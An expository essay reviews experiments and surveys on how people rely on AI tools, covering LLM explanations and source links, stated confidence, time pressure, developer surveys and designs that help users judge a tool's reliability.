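### Explanations and sources in language-model answers

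In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how people use answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their 308 US participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance using real chatbots. Half of Theta's answers were right. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

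The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With nothing added, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look plausible. The agreement fractions also include answers that people would have given without Theta, so the differences between the rows are more informative.

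Adding an explanation to Theta's answers increased people's agreement with them by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, people who saw an explanation were also more confident in their final answers (5.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92), although fewer of those answers were correct.

Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack the time or knowledge to assess an explanation judge it by superficial qualities such as fluency, which a language model's text usually has whether or not it is true. They also cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations. Developers often train these models on people's ratings of their answers, so this preference can shape how the models write. A new version of a model could therefore be more convincing than the previous one without being more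 accurate.

The experiment did not measure how accurate people thought Theta was. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured people's confidence in a model's answers after they had read its explanations. Their confidence matched the answers' accuracy much less well than the model's own confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' standard explanations evidently left out much of the information in the models' own confidence that could have helped readers judge which answers to doubt.

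Sources had a better effect than explanations. They increased agreement with Theta by 6.2 points when Theta was right and reduced agreement by 10 points when it was wrong. The links in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, so people who followed them could often discover that Theta was mistaken. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, and people clicked only about a quarter of the times they could have.

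When Theta was wrong but gave sources, people who clicked on them answered correctly 37.0% of the time, and those who didn't click answered correctly 24.2% of the time. When it was wrong and gave no sources, people answered correctly 19.5% of the time. We can't attribute the whole difference to clicking, because careful people may have been more likely both to click and to answer correctly. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Irrelevant links might have had the same effect on people who never opened them.

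Participants noticed some faults in the explanations. One of Theta's responses contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the populations it listed were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. However, the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. They happened to occur in three of the twelve wrong responses that included explanations, and those three questions may have been easier.

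A reader who rejects the claim about Brazil may just have spotted a bad answer, without lowering their estimate of Theta's overall accuracy. The same alternative to full mediation came up in the vessel experiments.

People can also miss more of a tool's mistakes without relying on it more overall. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants who could see the inner workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An increase in missed errors therefore does not by itself show that people think more highly of a tool.

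### Sounding sure

Many tools also display a confidence level with each answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond when this confidence is misplaced. They gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from what they believed was an AI system, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the twenty puzzles, while participants in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time on their own.

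Each piece of advice came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The statement was appropriate for eight puzzles, where the system was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. It was misleading for seven, where the system was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. The system was moderately confident for the other five.

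After people saw the advice, the share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points when the system's stated confidence was appropriate, but by only 2 points when it was misleading. Fregosi and colleagues also calculated the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.14 when the system was only slightly confident in its wrong advice and 0.46 when it was highly confident.

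Low confidence also led people to reject correct advice. A similar score compared how often people rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it, after getting the puzzle wrong themselves. It was 0.53 when the system showed high confidence and 5.96 when it showed slight confidence, so in the second case most people turned down advice they needed.

The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed when the system's confidence did not fit its answers, but people who simply followed the system when it sounded sure would have produced the same scores. Wrong advice with misleading confidence is, by definition, wrong advice given with high confidence, so for wrong advice, comparing appropriate with misleading confidence is the same as comparing low with high confidence.

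They would also have been relying on a poor signal, because the system's high or low confidence was appropriate for only eight of the fifteen puzzles. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, by contrast, higher confidence scores did not reliably make people follow the model. Perhaps a phrase like "highly confident" affects people more than a percentage does, or people defer more readily on logic puzzles than on questions about dating.

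Each puzzle always came with the same advice and the same level of confidence, and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may therefore come from the puzzles themselves. If people found it easier to recognise the right answer in the puzzles with appropriate confidence, they would have gained more from the advice on those puzzles regardless of the confidence shown.

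Confidence is hard to relate to the claim about noticing improvements because it applies to a single answer. Someone may accept more advice because more of it sounds confident, while still believing that the tool is right about half the time. Participants rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale), but rating an answer's usefulness is different from estimating the tool's reliability.

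### Agreement with oneself

Users without feedback often have only their own opinions to judge a tool by. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people do this in three randomised experiments. When participants knew nothing about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This effect changed when they were given information about the model's overall performance, and it also depended on how confident they were in the cases where they and the model disagreed.

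Users can reasonably focus on the questions they feel sure about if their confidence is justified. Suppose a user is right on 95% of the yes-or-no questions she feels sure about, and her errors are unrelated to the tool's. A tool that is right 70% of the time will agree with her on 68% of them, and one that is right 90% of the time will agree on 86%. Agreement rises by 18 points, so it reflects most of the 20-point improvement in accuracy. On questions where she is right only 55% of the time, agreement rises only from 52% to 54%, so she would learn almost nothing about the improvement.

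A user who judges a tool by how often it agrees with her confident answers will misjudge it when some of those answers are wrong and the tool makes the same mistakes. Suppose she feels sure of her answers to 100 questions, but only 80 are right. Her old tool gives the same 20 wrong answers, so it agrees with her every time. A new version gets all 100 right, so it agrees with her on only 80. The tool has improved from 80% to 100% accuracy on these questions, but it seems less accurate to her. Even if she watches it closely, she may use it less because of the improvement.

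This is an extreme case, but a tool that learns from people's judgements is likely to share some of their mistakes. Correcting those mistakes would make the tool more accurate, but its answers would match people's judgements less often.

### Asking users to correct the tool

Some systems ask users to correct mistakes so that the system can learn from them. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that this made users think worse of the system, even when it then improved. They asked 153 people on Mechanical Turk to review ninety images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Half the groups only marked each result as right or wrong. The other groups also fixed the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would use their corrections to update itself after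 every thirty images.

The researchers had decided in advance whether the system's accuracy would rise from 70% to 80% to 90%, fall from 90% to 70%, or stay at 80%, so the system did not learn anything. People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, and the researchers did not detect that this depended on whether it improved. The effects were modest, explaining 3.5% of the variance in the error of people's accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variance in trust.

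Participants whose system improved were much more likely to report an improvement than those whose system stayed the same (Cohen's *d* = 1.37), yet their trust at the end was not detectably higher. So people can notice that a tool has become more reliable without trusting it more. Here too, though, they may have been rating their trust over the whole session, in which the system made 18 mistakes whichever group they were in. The experiment did not measure whether they would have relied on the system.

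Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting mistakes makes them more memorable. But the people who corrected boxes also had a reason to be disappointed, because they expected the system to learn from them. In a July 2026 follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan separated these explanations. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed faces with a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some corrected the boxes and others only marked them right or wrong. Within each group, some believed that the system was learning from them and others did not.

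People's beliefs about the updates made no detectable difference, which counts against disappointment as the explanation. But correcting boxes also had a weaker effect than before, just short of statistical significance for perceived accuracy (*p* = 0.050) and not significant for trust. The only significant result was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse.

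The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively right answer, which fits the 2020 results better than the new ones. The researchers also reused their 2020 data for two of the new experiment's four groups, so the experiment is not an independent replication.

The other two experiments, with 144 people on Mechanical Turk and 94 students, used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. Some participants corrected its decisions, some also changed its list of the words that mattered most, and others gave no feedback. Neither kind of correction detectably affected trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues propose that choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like fixing mistakes and more like teaching the program to think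 the way you do. That is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways. For example, people can see immediately that a box is around something other than a face, but they have to read some of a passage to tell that the program misclassified it.

The program was right 80% of the time in every round, but participants thought it was improving, whether or not they gave corrections. In the face experiment, where accuracy was also constant, they thought the system was getting worse. So people can perceive an improvement that hasn't happened, even when the tool's explanations and tone stay the same. If perceived reliability and use rise together, a developer still can't conclude that users have noticed a real improvement.

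### Belief, time pressure and the effort of checking

Bias can also increase when people have less time, even if their opinion of the tool stays the same. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by asking 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in twenty tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit.

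With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for a type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, a participant who had been on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, a participant moved from the wrong side to the correct one, again matching the AI.

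The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so it understates how often participants who were right gave in to wrong advice. But it may include changes that the AI did not cause. Someone who estimates 27% may estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens.

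Time pressure did not make these errors more common, with 19 cases in each condition, but it did make people rely more on the AI. To measure reliance, the researchers took the distance each person's second estimate had moved from their first and divided it by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI's estimate. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means adopting the AI's estimate. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.017).

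This score also counts random movement as reliance, even when the person moves away from the advice. Suppose someone first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50%, and two weeks later the person estimates 20%. Their score is 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25. If hurried estimates are more erratic, part of the increase from 0.48 to 0.54 may be noise. In a separate analysis that accounted for direction, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose under time pressure, from 0.41 to 0.48.

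In the cases of automation bias, errors seemed to get larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

If the pathologists did rely on the AI more under time pressure, that doesn't mean they thought it was more accurate. The countdown gave them no new information about the AI's accuracy, but it made their unaided estimates worse. Under Dzindolet and colleagues' decision rule, people who trust their own estimate less should give more weight to the machine's. Rosbach and colleagues measured confidence and experience but not how accurate the pathologists thought the AI was, so their data can't show how much of the reliance came from believing it was accurate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident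 in their assisted estimates relied on it more, but they may have felt confident because those estimates were close to the AI's.

Correcting a mistake took participants as much effort as accepting the advice, because they had to enter a number either way. At work, accepting a suggestion may take one click while checking it takes several minutes. If each check takes two minutes and the tool is right 90% of the time, a user who checks every answer spends 20 minutes for each error she finds. If the tool improves to 95%, she spends 40. A user who thinks finding an error is worth half an hour of her time would check everything before the improvement and nothing after it, provided she noticed the change. She would then accept all of the better tool's wrong answers, which are one in twenty, so more errors would get past her than before.

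## Reasons for using a tool other than believing it accurate

People doing several tasks at once are under pressure, much like the pathologists working against a countdown, and may welcome a tool that takes over one task even if it often makes mistakes. Their use of the tool could then rise or stay high for reasons that have little to do with how reliable they think it is.

### Army aviators and two levels of reliability

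*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory of seventeen active-duty aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In a simulation, the aviators did four jobs at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any of these jobs at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance on a job fell too low.

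Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes each. The automation was roughly 70% reliable in two of them and 90% reliable in the other two, but the aviators used it for about the same share of the time at both levels. Before the trials, they filled in a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust technology, and after each trial they filled in one about their trust in this automation. Neither score predicted how much they used it.

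Aviators' use of the automation depended on the type of job. Across the 68 trials, they switched it on without a prompt in 59 trials for managing resources and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. Ranes and colleagues suggest that people hand over the first two jobs more often because those jobs need continuous attention. Workload also mattered, at least when a prompt appeared. Aviators rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one.

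Nobody asked the aviators how often they thought the automation was right, so the results don't show that perceived reliability had nothing to do with use. If the aviators didn't notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability in such short trials, their unchanged use is what the claim predicts. Ranes and colleagues think both levels may have been good enough for people with three other tasks to do.

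The finding about trust is also less striking because the experiment had only seventeen people. With a sample that small, a correlation between one score per person and use has to be about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The average correlation between trust and dependence in Patton's review was 0.15, which an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect.

The link between workload and use is also a correlation. The researchers did assign two sequences of easy and hard periods, and which sequence people got made no detectable difference to use, but both sequences included both kinds of period. The differences between jobs are harder to dismiss, because they were large and came from the same people in the same trials. The aviators may have thought the automation was better at tracking than at communications. If not, they used it more for some jobs because those jobs were more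 of a burden.

### When a tool that is often wrong is worth using

Dzindolet and colleagues' decision rule leaves out how much work each option takes, which matters a great deal for some tools. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a function herself. An AI tool can draft it in seconds, and she needs 5 minutes to check the draft. If the draft is wrong, she spends another 40 minutes finding the fault and writing the function properly. If she thinks the tool is right with probability *q*, she expects the job to take 5 + 40(1 − *q*) minutes with the tool.

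That is less than 30 minutes whenever *q* is above 37.5%. She should therefore use a tool she believes is wrong more often than right, even if she hardly ever makes a mistake herself. This assumes that her check catches every error, so a bad draft wastes her time but does no other harm.

Her estimate of the tool's reliability still matters, because if it fell to 30% she would go back to writing the function herself. But other changes can also affect whether she uses the tool. If an automatic test cuts the checking time from 5 minutes to 2, the tool becomes worth using at any reliability above 30%. Someone who had stopped using it because they thought it was right a third of the time would start again without changing their mind about its accuracy.

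### Programmers who use AI and distrust it

Many programmers seem to use AI tools for reasons other than believing them accurate. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked in its yearly surveys from 2023 to 2025, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" The share who did rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

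While use rose by 17 points, trust in the tools' accuracy fell by 10. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), about 33% of respondents somewhat or highly trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools as part of your development workflow", and 46% distrusted it. The year before, 43% had trusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

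The 2026 figures can't extend either series because Stack Overflow changed both questions. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) quotes the new question on use as "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" Respondents ticked the kinds of tool they used or said they used none. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* puts the second group at 17.2%, so about 83% used AI.

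The new question on trust, in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow". The word "accuracy" was gone, and the answers now described conditions for trusting AI:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trusts it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
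| Trusts it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Does not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow counts everyone who chose one of the four kinds of trust and reports that 87% had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". (Its 2025 survey put the figure at 33%.) This is not good evidence of an increase, because a programmer who trusts AI code only after testing it counts towards the 87% but could easily have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025.

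Even the earlier trend needs some caution. Waters (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow Survey* that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels, so its most active users are more likely to take part. The mix of respondents may also change from year to year.

Comparisons within a single year avoid that last problem. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. That is what we would expect if trust leads to use, though daily use may also build trust by teaching people to get better results. Yet about half of the daily users did not report trusting AI. Since 47% of all respondents used AI tools daily, these users made up roughly a quarter of respondents.

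Low trust does not have to mean a low estimate of reliability, though. A programmer who gives an AI tool harder work this year than last may see more failures and trust it less, while still believing that it has improved. One apparent piece of evidence that people did notice an improvement seems to rest on a mistake. Stack Overflow reports that the share of professional developers who thought AI tools struggled with complex tasks fell from 35% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, but its own table for 2025 shows that 41% of professionals rated the tools bad or very poor at such tasks. The 29% matches the share who rated them good or very good.

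These surveys also don't measure how reliable the tools were, so they can't show how use responds to an improvement. They show only that many more people took up AI tools in a year when fewer people said they trusted them.

### Useful without being accurate

Programmers distinguish between whether a tool is helpful and whether it is accurate. In the 2025 survey, 60% of respondents viewed using AI tools in their work favourably, nearly twice the share who trusted the tools' accuracy. Stack Overflow also asked about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human intervention. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that agents had made them more productive, but only 37% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code.

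A survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, a programming software company, gives some of the reasons. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report on the survey, 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. Among regular users, 76% reported faster coding and 48% reported less mental effort. But 58% of developers reported spending more time reviewing AI output, and 42% reported spending more time correcting or rewriting it. The time saved on writing may still be worth more than the time lost on checking. These are the quantities in the programmer's calculation above, although JetBrains asked developers only whether they noticed each effect, not how many minutes it was worth.

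Experiments that measured speed, rather than relying on people's reports of it, have produced conflicting results. Libnanews' *Developers* describes a paper that combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies randomly gave some developers access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the opposite in 2025. In its trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average.

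The settings may explain part of the difference. People who know a project well can write code for it quickly and notice when a draft doesn't suit it, so they save less time by using the tool and spend more time fixing its drafts. In the earlier example, an expert who could write the function in 10 minutes would need the tool to be right more than 87.5% of the time, if the other times stayed the same. The tool could therefore waste her time but be worth using for a newcomer, even if it was equally reliable for both.

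### Employers' rules, prices and pressure

People do not always choose whether to use a tool. An employer can require or forbid it, which can change use overnight. In 2025, 28% of the developers who answered Stack Overflow's question agreed that strict company rules did not allow them to use AI agents. If their employers dropped these rules, some of them would probably start using agents even if their opinion of agents had not improved. Price can have the same effect. In the survey, 53% agreed that the cost of some agent platforms was a barrier.

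It is harder to say how much of the recent growth is due to employers. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI agents daily at work rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in another from April 2026. Stack Overflow says executive sponsorship helps shape which tools companies use. It also suggests that students and academic researchers use AI less because they don't have the usual workplace productivity goals, and perhaps because they worry about accuracy.

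The figures only weakly support the idea that people use the tools because of their employers' goals. Daily use was 28% among academic researchers, 38% among students and 40% among developers. If employers' goals were the main reason for daily use, we would expect a larger gap between students and developers. Daily use was higher among senior executives, at 50%, although they are the least likely to be following someone else's orders.

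Pressure can also come from outside the company. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), finds coding with AI less fulfilling than writing code himself. His manager isn't pushing him to use it, but he fears he will be left behind if he doesn't keep up. He is one person, and he may also think the tools are accurate. But he would have the same reason to use them if he thought they were mediocre, as long as he expected other engineers to keep using them.

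A mandate to use a tool counts against the broadest reading of "only" but not against full mediation, because the mandate is not in itself an effect of the tool's reliability. However, an employer may issue it because the tool has improved, and the improvement then raises use through the employer's beliefs, whatever the workers think. Defenders of the claim could reply that somebody still had to notice the improvement, but the claim would then be about the person who decides whether the tool is used, not the person who uses it.

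Workplace usage figures are easy to misread when staff are required to use a tool. Suppose a company installs a more accurate version of a tool in March, starts requiring staff to use it the same month, and sees use triple by June. The company can't tell from the increase whether staff noticed the improvement. To find out, it would need to ask them how accurate they think the tool is, or introduce the new version and the new rule at different times.

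### Whether perceived reliability still governs checking

Workload, cost or an employer may lead people to open a tool, but defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that in all these cases people still have to decide what to do with its output, and that their view of its accuracy should affect that decision. Someone who must use an AI tool and thinks it is usually wrong can check every line, or discard the draft and write the code herself. The British rail signallers behaved a little like this when they left their automatic system on but stepped in to change particular decisions.

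The reply fits the user who needed two minutes for each check, thought finding an error was worth half an hour, and stopped checking once she saw that her tool had improved from 90% to 95%. But her decision also depends on the stakes. She wouldn't check at either level of accuracy if finding an error were worth only ten minutes to her, as it might be in a rough prototype, and she would check at both if it were worth an hour.

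Much of the survey evidence fits the reply. Nearly half of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trust AI when they can easily verify its output. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems already in service. People evidently limit what they let AI do, but they might set the same limits even if they thought it was equally accurate at every task, because a mistake in a working system can do more damage than one in a draft.

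Another survey raises a problem for the reply. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's shared record). So at least 48% of the developers must have lacked full trust in AI code and still sometimes committed it unchecked.

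That is less damning than it sounds, because someone who thinks AI code is right 99% of the time does not fully trust it but can sensibly skip checking a prototype. The survey found that developers used AI more widely where errors matter less, with 88% using it for prototypes and 58% for critical services. Sonar also has a commercial interest in finding that developers check too little. But 38% of the developers said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing code written by people, so some may skip checks they believe they need because checking is too much work. Wanting to save effort would then lead developers both to use AI and to skip checks.

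To test the reply properly, researchers would have to ask people how accurate they think a tool is and then record how much they check it, with the stakes and the effort of checking held constant. None of these surveys did both. The Army researchers recorded the aviators' eye movements, which could show how closely they watched each automated job, but left those data for later analysis. The aviators did not rate their workload as lower when they used the automation more, and Ranes and colleagues infer that they kept watching over it. They may be right, but people who switch on automation when they are busiest will report a high workload even if it helps them.

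Even if the reply is right, full mediation still fails. Like the driver who looks over each proposed route, a programmer who checks every draft will accept more of them when the tool improves, whether or not she notices the improvement.

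## Designs that help people see how reliable a tool is

Most users can't check everything a tool produces, so they need both a realistic idea of its overall accuracy and some way to recognise its mistakes. Designs that provide these aim to match people's reliance on the tool to its actual reliability, not to increase use. If a tool is right 55% of the time and its users are right 75% of the time, a good design may well lead them to use it less.

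### Why an accurate estimate is not enough

Suppose an aid answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, its user answers 75% correctly, and she knows both figures. If she knows nothing else, she should accept every recommendation, and she will be right 90% of the time. To do better, she has to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

It is hard to improve on a good aid by rejecting some of its answers. If an aid answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a user who rejects 5% of its right answers loses 4.5 points and must reject 45% of its wrong answers to break even. To do better than this aid alone, she must reject its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects its right ones. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, about 2.3 times would be enough. So as a tool improves, its users must be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones to add anything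 to it.

A user should not accept 90% of an aid's advice just because the aid is right 90% of the time. If she chose at random which advice to reject, she would be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, worked out how acceptance and accuracy are related in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an aid is right with probability *q*, and its user accepts a share *A* of its advice but can't tell right advice from wrong. Her expected accuracy is

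*Aq* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *q*)

If the aid is better than chance, the user's accuracy rises steadily with *A*, the share of advice accepted. With a 90% accurate aid, a user who accepts 70% of the advice at random is right 66% of the time, and one who accepts 85% is right 78% of the time. A new screen design that raised acceptance from 70% to 85% would therefore seem to have improved people's decisions by 12 percentage points, even though they had become no better at spotting the aid's mistakes.

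Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a user can't be more accurate than the aid if she accepts less than 2*q* − 1 of its advice, where *q* is the aid's accuracy, however well she chooses what to accept. For an aid that is right 90% of the time, that limit is 80%. If she rejects more than 20 of 100 recommendations, at most 10 of those she rejects are wrong, so she loses more right answers than she gains by correcting wrong ones.

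In a hypothetical example, they compare two designs for an aid that is right 70% of the time. At first, people accept half the advice at random and are right 50% of the time. With the first design, they accept 30 of 100 recommendations, all correct, and reject the other 70, of which 40 are correct. With the second, they accept 90, including all 30 wrong ones, and reject 10 correct ones. Both designs raise people's accuracy to 60%, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would not see that the first made people too sceptical and the second led them to accept every wrong recommendation.

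*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates two kinds of loss, one from relying on the tool too much or too little overall, and the other from failing to tell when to rely on it. A correct accuracy figure could reduce the first if people believed it and acted on it, but the speed daters did so only to a limited extent. Users need information about individual cases to reduce the second.

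### Showing the aid's reasoning

Designers can provide that information by showing how an aid arrived at its advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Some participants saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Others also saw which conditions, such as thunderstorms, it had taken into account and how much each had changed the scores.

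The aid gave accurate information on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Participants were told that it was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", and they learned after each mission whether it had been right.

Gegoff and colleagues counted a "hit" when a person accepted a correct recommendation and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Among people who saw only the final scores, those with the less reliable aid had fewer hits. Among people who saw the full calculation, there was no detectable difference between the two aids. Overall, the fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%. Because a hit required both judgements to be correct, some of this gain may have come from people checking the information better, not from being more willing to accept good advice.

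The fuller display didn't help people reject wrong recommendations. People who saw it rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked at the calculation less closely when they expected it to be right. The evidence for the drop in rejections is modest, because each person with the more reliable aid saw at most twelve wrong recommendations, and people who saw only that aid's final scores rejected about the same share (67%).

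People trusted the more reliable aid more, but the fuller display had no detectable effect on trust. So a design can help people use good advice without raising their trust in the tool, by letting them see that a particular piece of advice is sound.

The display suited this aid unusually well because all of the aid's mistakes came from leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect, and the screen showed those steps. The fluent explanations that language models attach to their answers don't necessarily show the step that went wrong, and they made people agree more even with wrong answers.

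### Adding the aid's confidence

Checking even a clear display of the calculation takes time, so it would help to know when checking is worthwhile. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) therefore added a confidence statement to the same kind of task. The aid's recommendation was right on 75% of missions. For 67 of the 131 students, the aid also stated whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students correctly learned in training that the aid was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% when "somewhat" confident. All 131 students did 100 missions with the aid's calculation on the screen and 100 without it.

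Showing the calculation raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91% without confidence statements, and from 87% to 91% with them. Students rejected wrong advice 72% or 73% of the time in every condition. At these rates, students who saw the full calculation chose the right vehicle on about 87% of missions, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. They had been right on about 83% of their twenty practice missions without the aid, so they probably did only a little better with it than alone.

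The confidence statements had no detectable overall effect on any outcome, although people did respond to the level of confidence stated. They accepted correct advice more often when it was "highly" confident than when it was "somewhat" confident (91% versus 87%), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (64% versus 74%).

These students may have had little to gain from accepting more of the "highly" confident advice. They were right on about 88% of the missions where they received it. Accepting all of it would have raised that to 90%, and their accuracy over all missions by only about one point. Honest confidence statements might help more in a task where people can't check the advice themselves.

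In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested whether the value of showing an AI's confidence depends on how good the AI is. They asked 135 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than people usually are at this task, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice. Others saw the categories shaded green, with darker shades for those the classifier rated more likely.

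| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as accurate | No detectable effect | +41% |
| More accurate | +14% | −30% |

If 70% of final answers would otherwise have been correct, a 23% drop in the odds would lower that share to about 64%, and a 14% rise would increase it to about 73%. With the worst classifier, the display did the most harm and also led people to change their answers more often. With the best one, people changed their answers less but got more of them right, probably because they could see when it was unsure. A developer who tracked only use would have recorded this improvement in reliance as a failure.

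The results on changed answers are hard to compare with a switch fraction because the shaded display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, and people may have changed to one of those instead of its main recommendation. The effects may also be less certain than they look, because each group had only 20 to 24 people and the analysis as described adjusted for how distorted the pictures were but not for differences between people.

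Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the worst classifier's display did harm because that classifier's confidence matched its accuracy least well. Their experiment can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the classifier's low accuracy, but the explanation is plausible given how misleading confidence affected people's answers to logic puzzles.

### Discouraging people from accepting too much

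Other designs try to make people more careful. In Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

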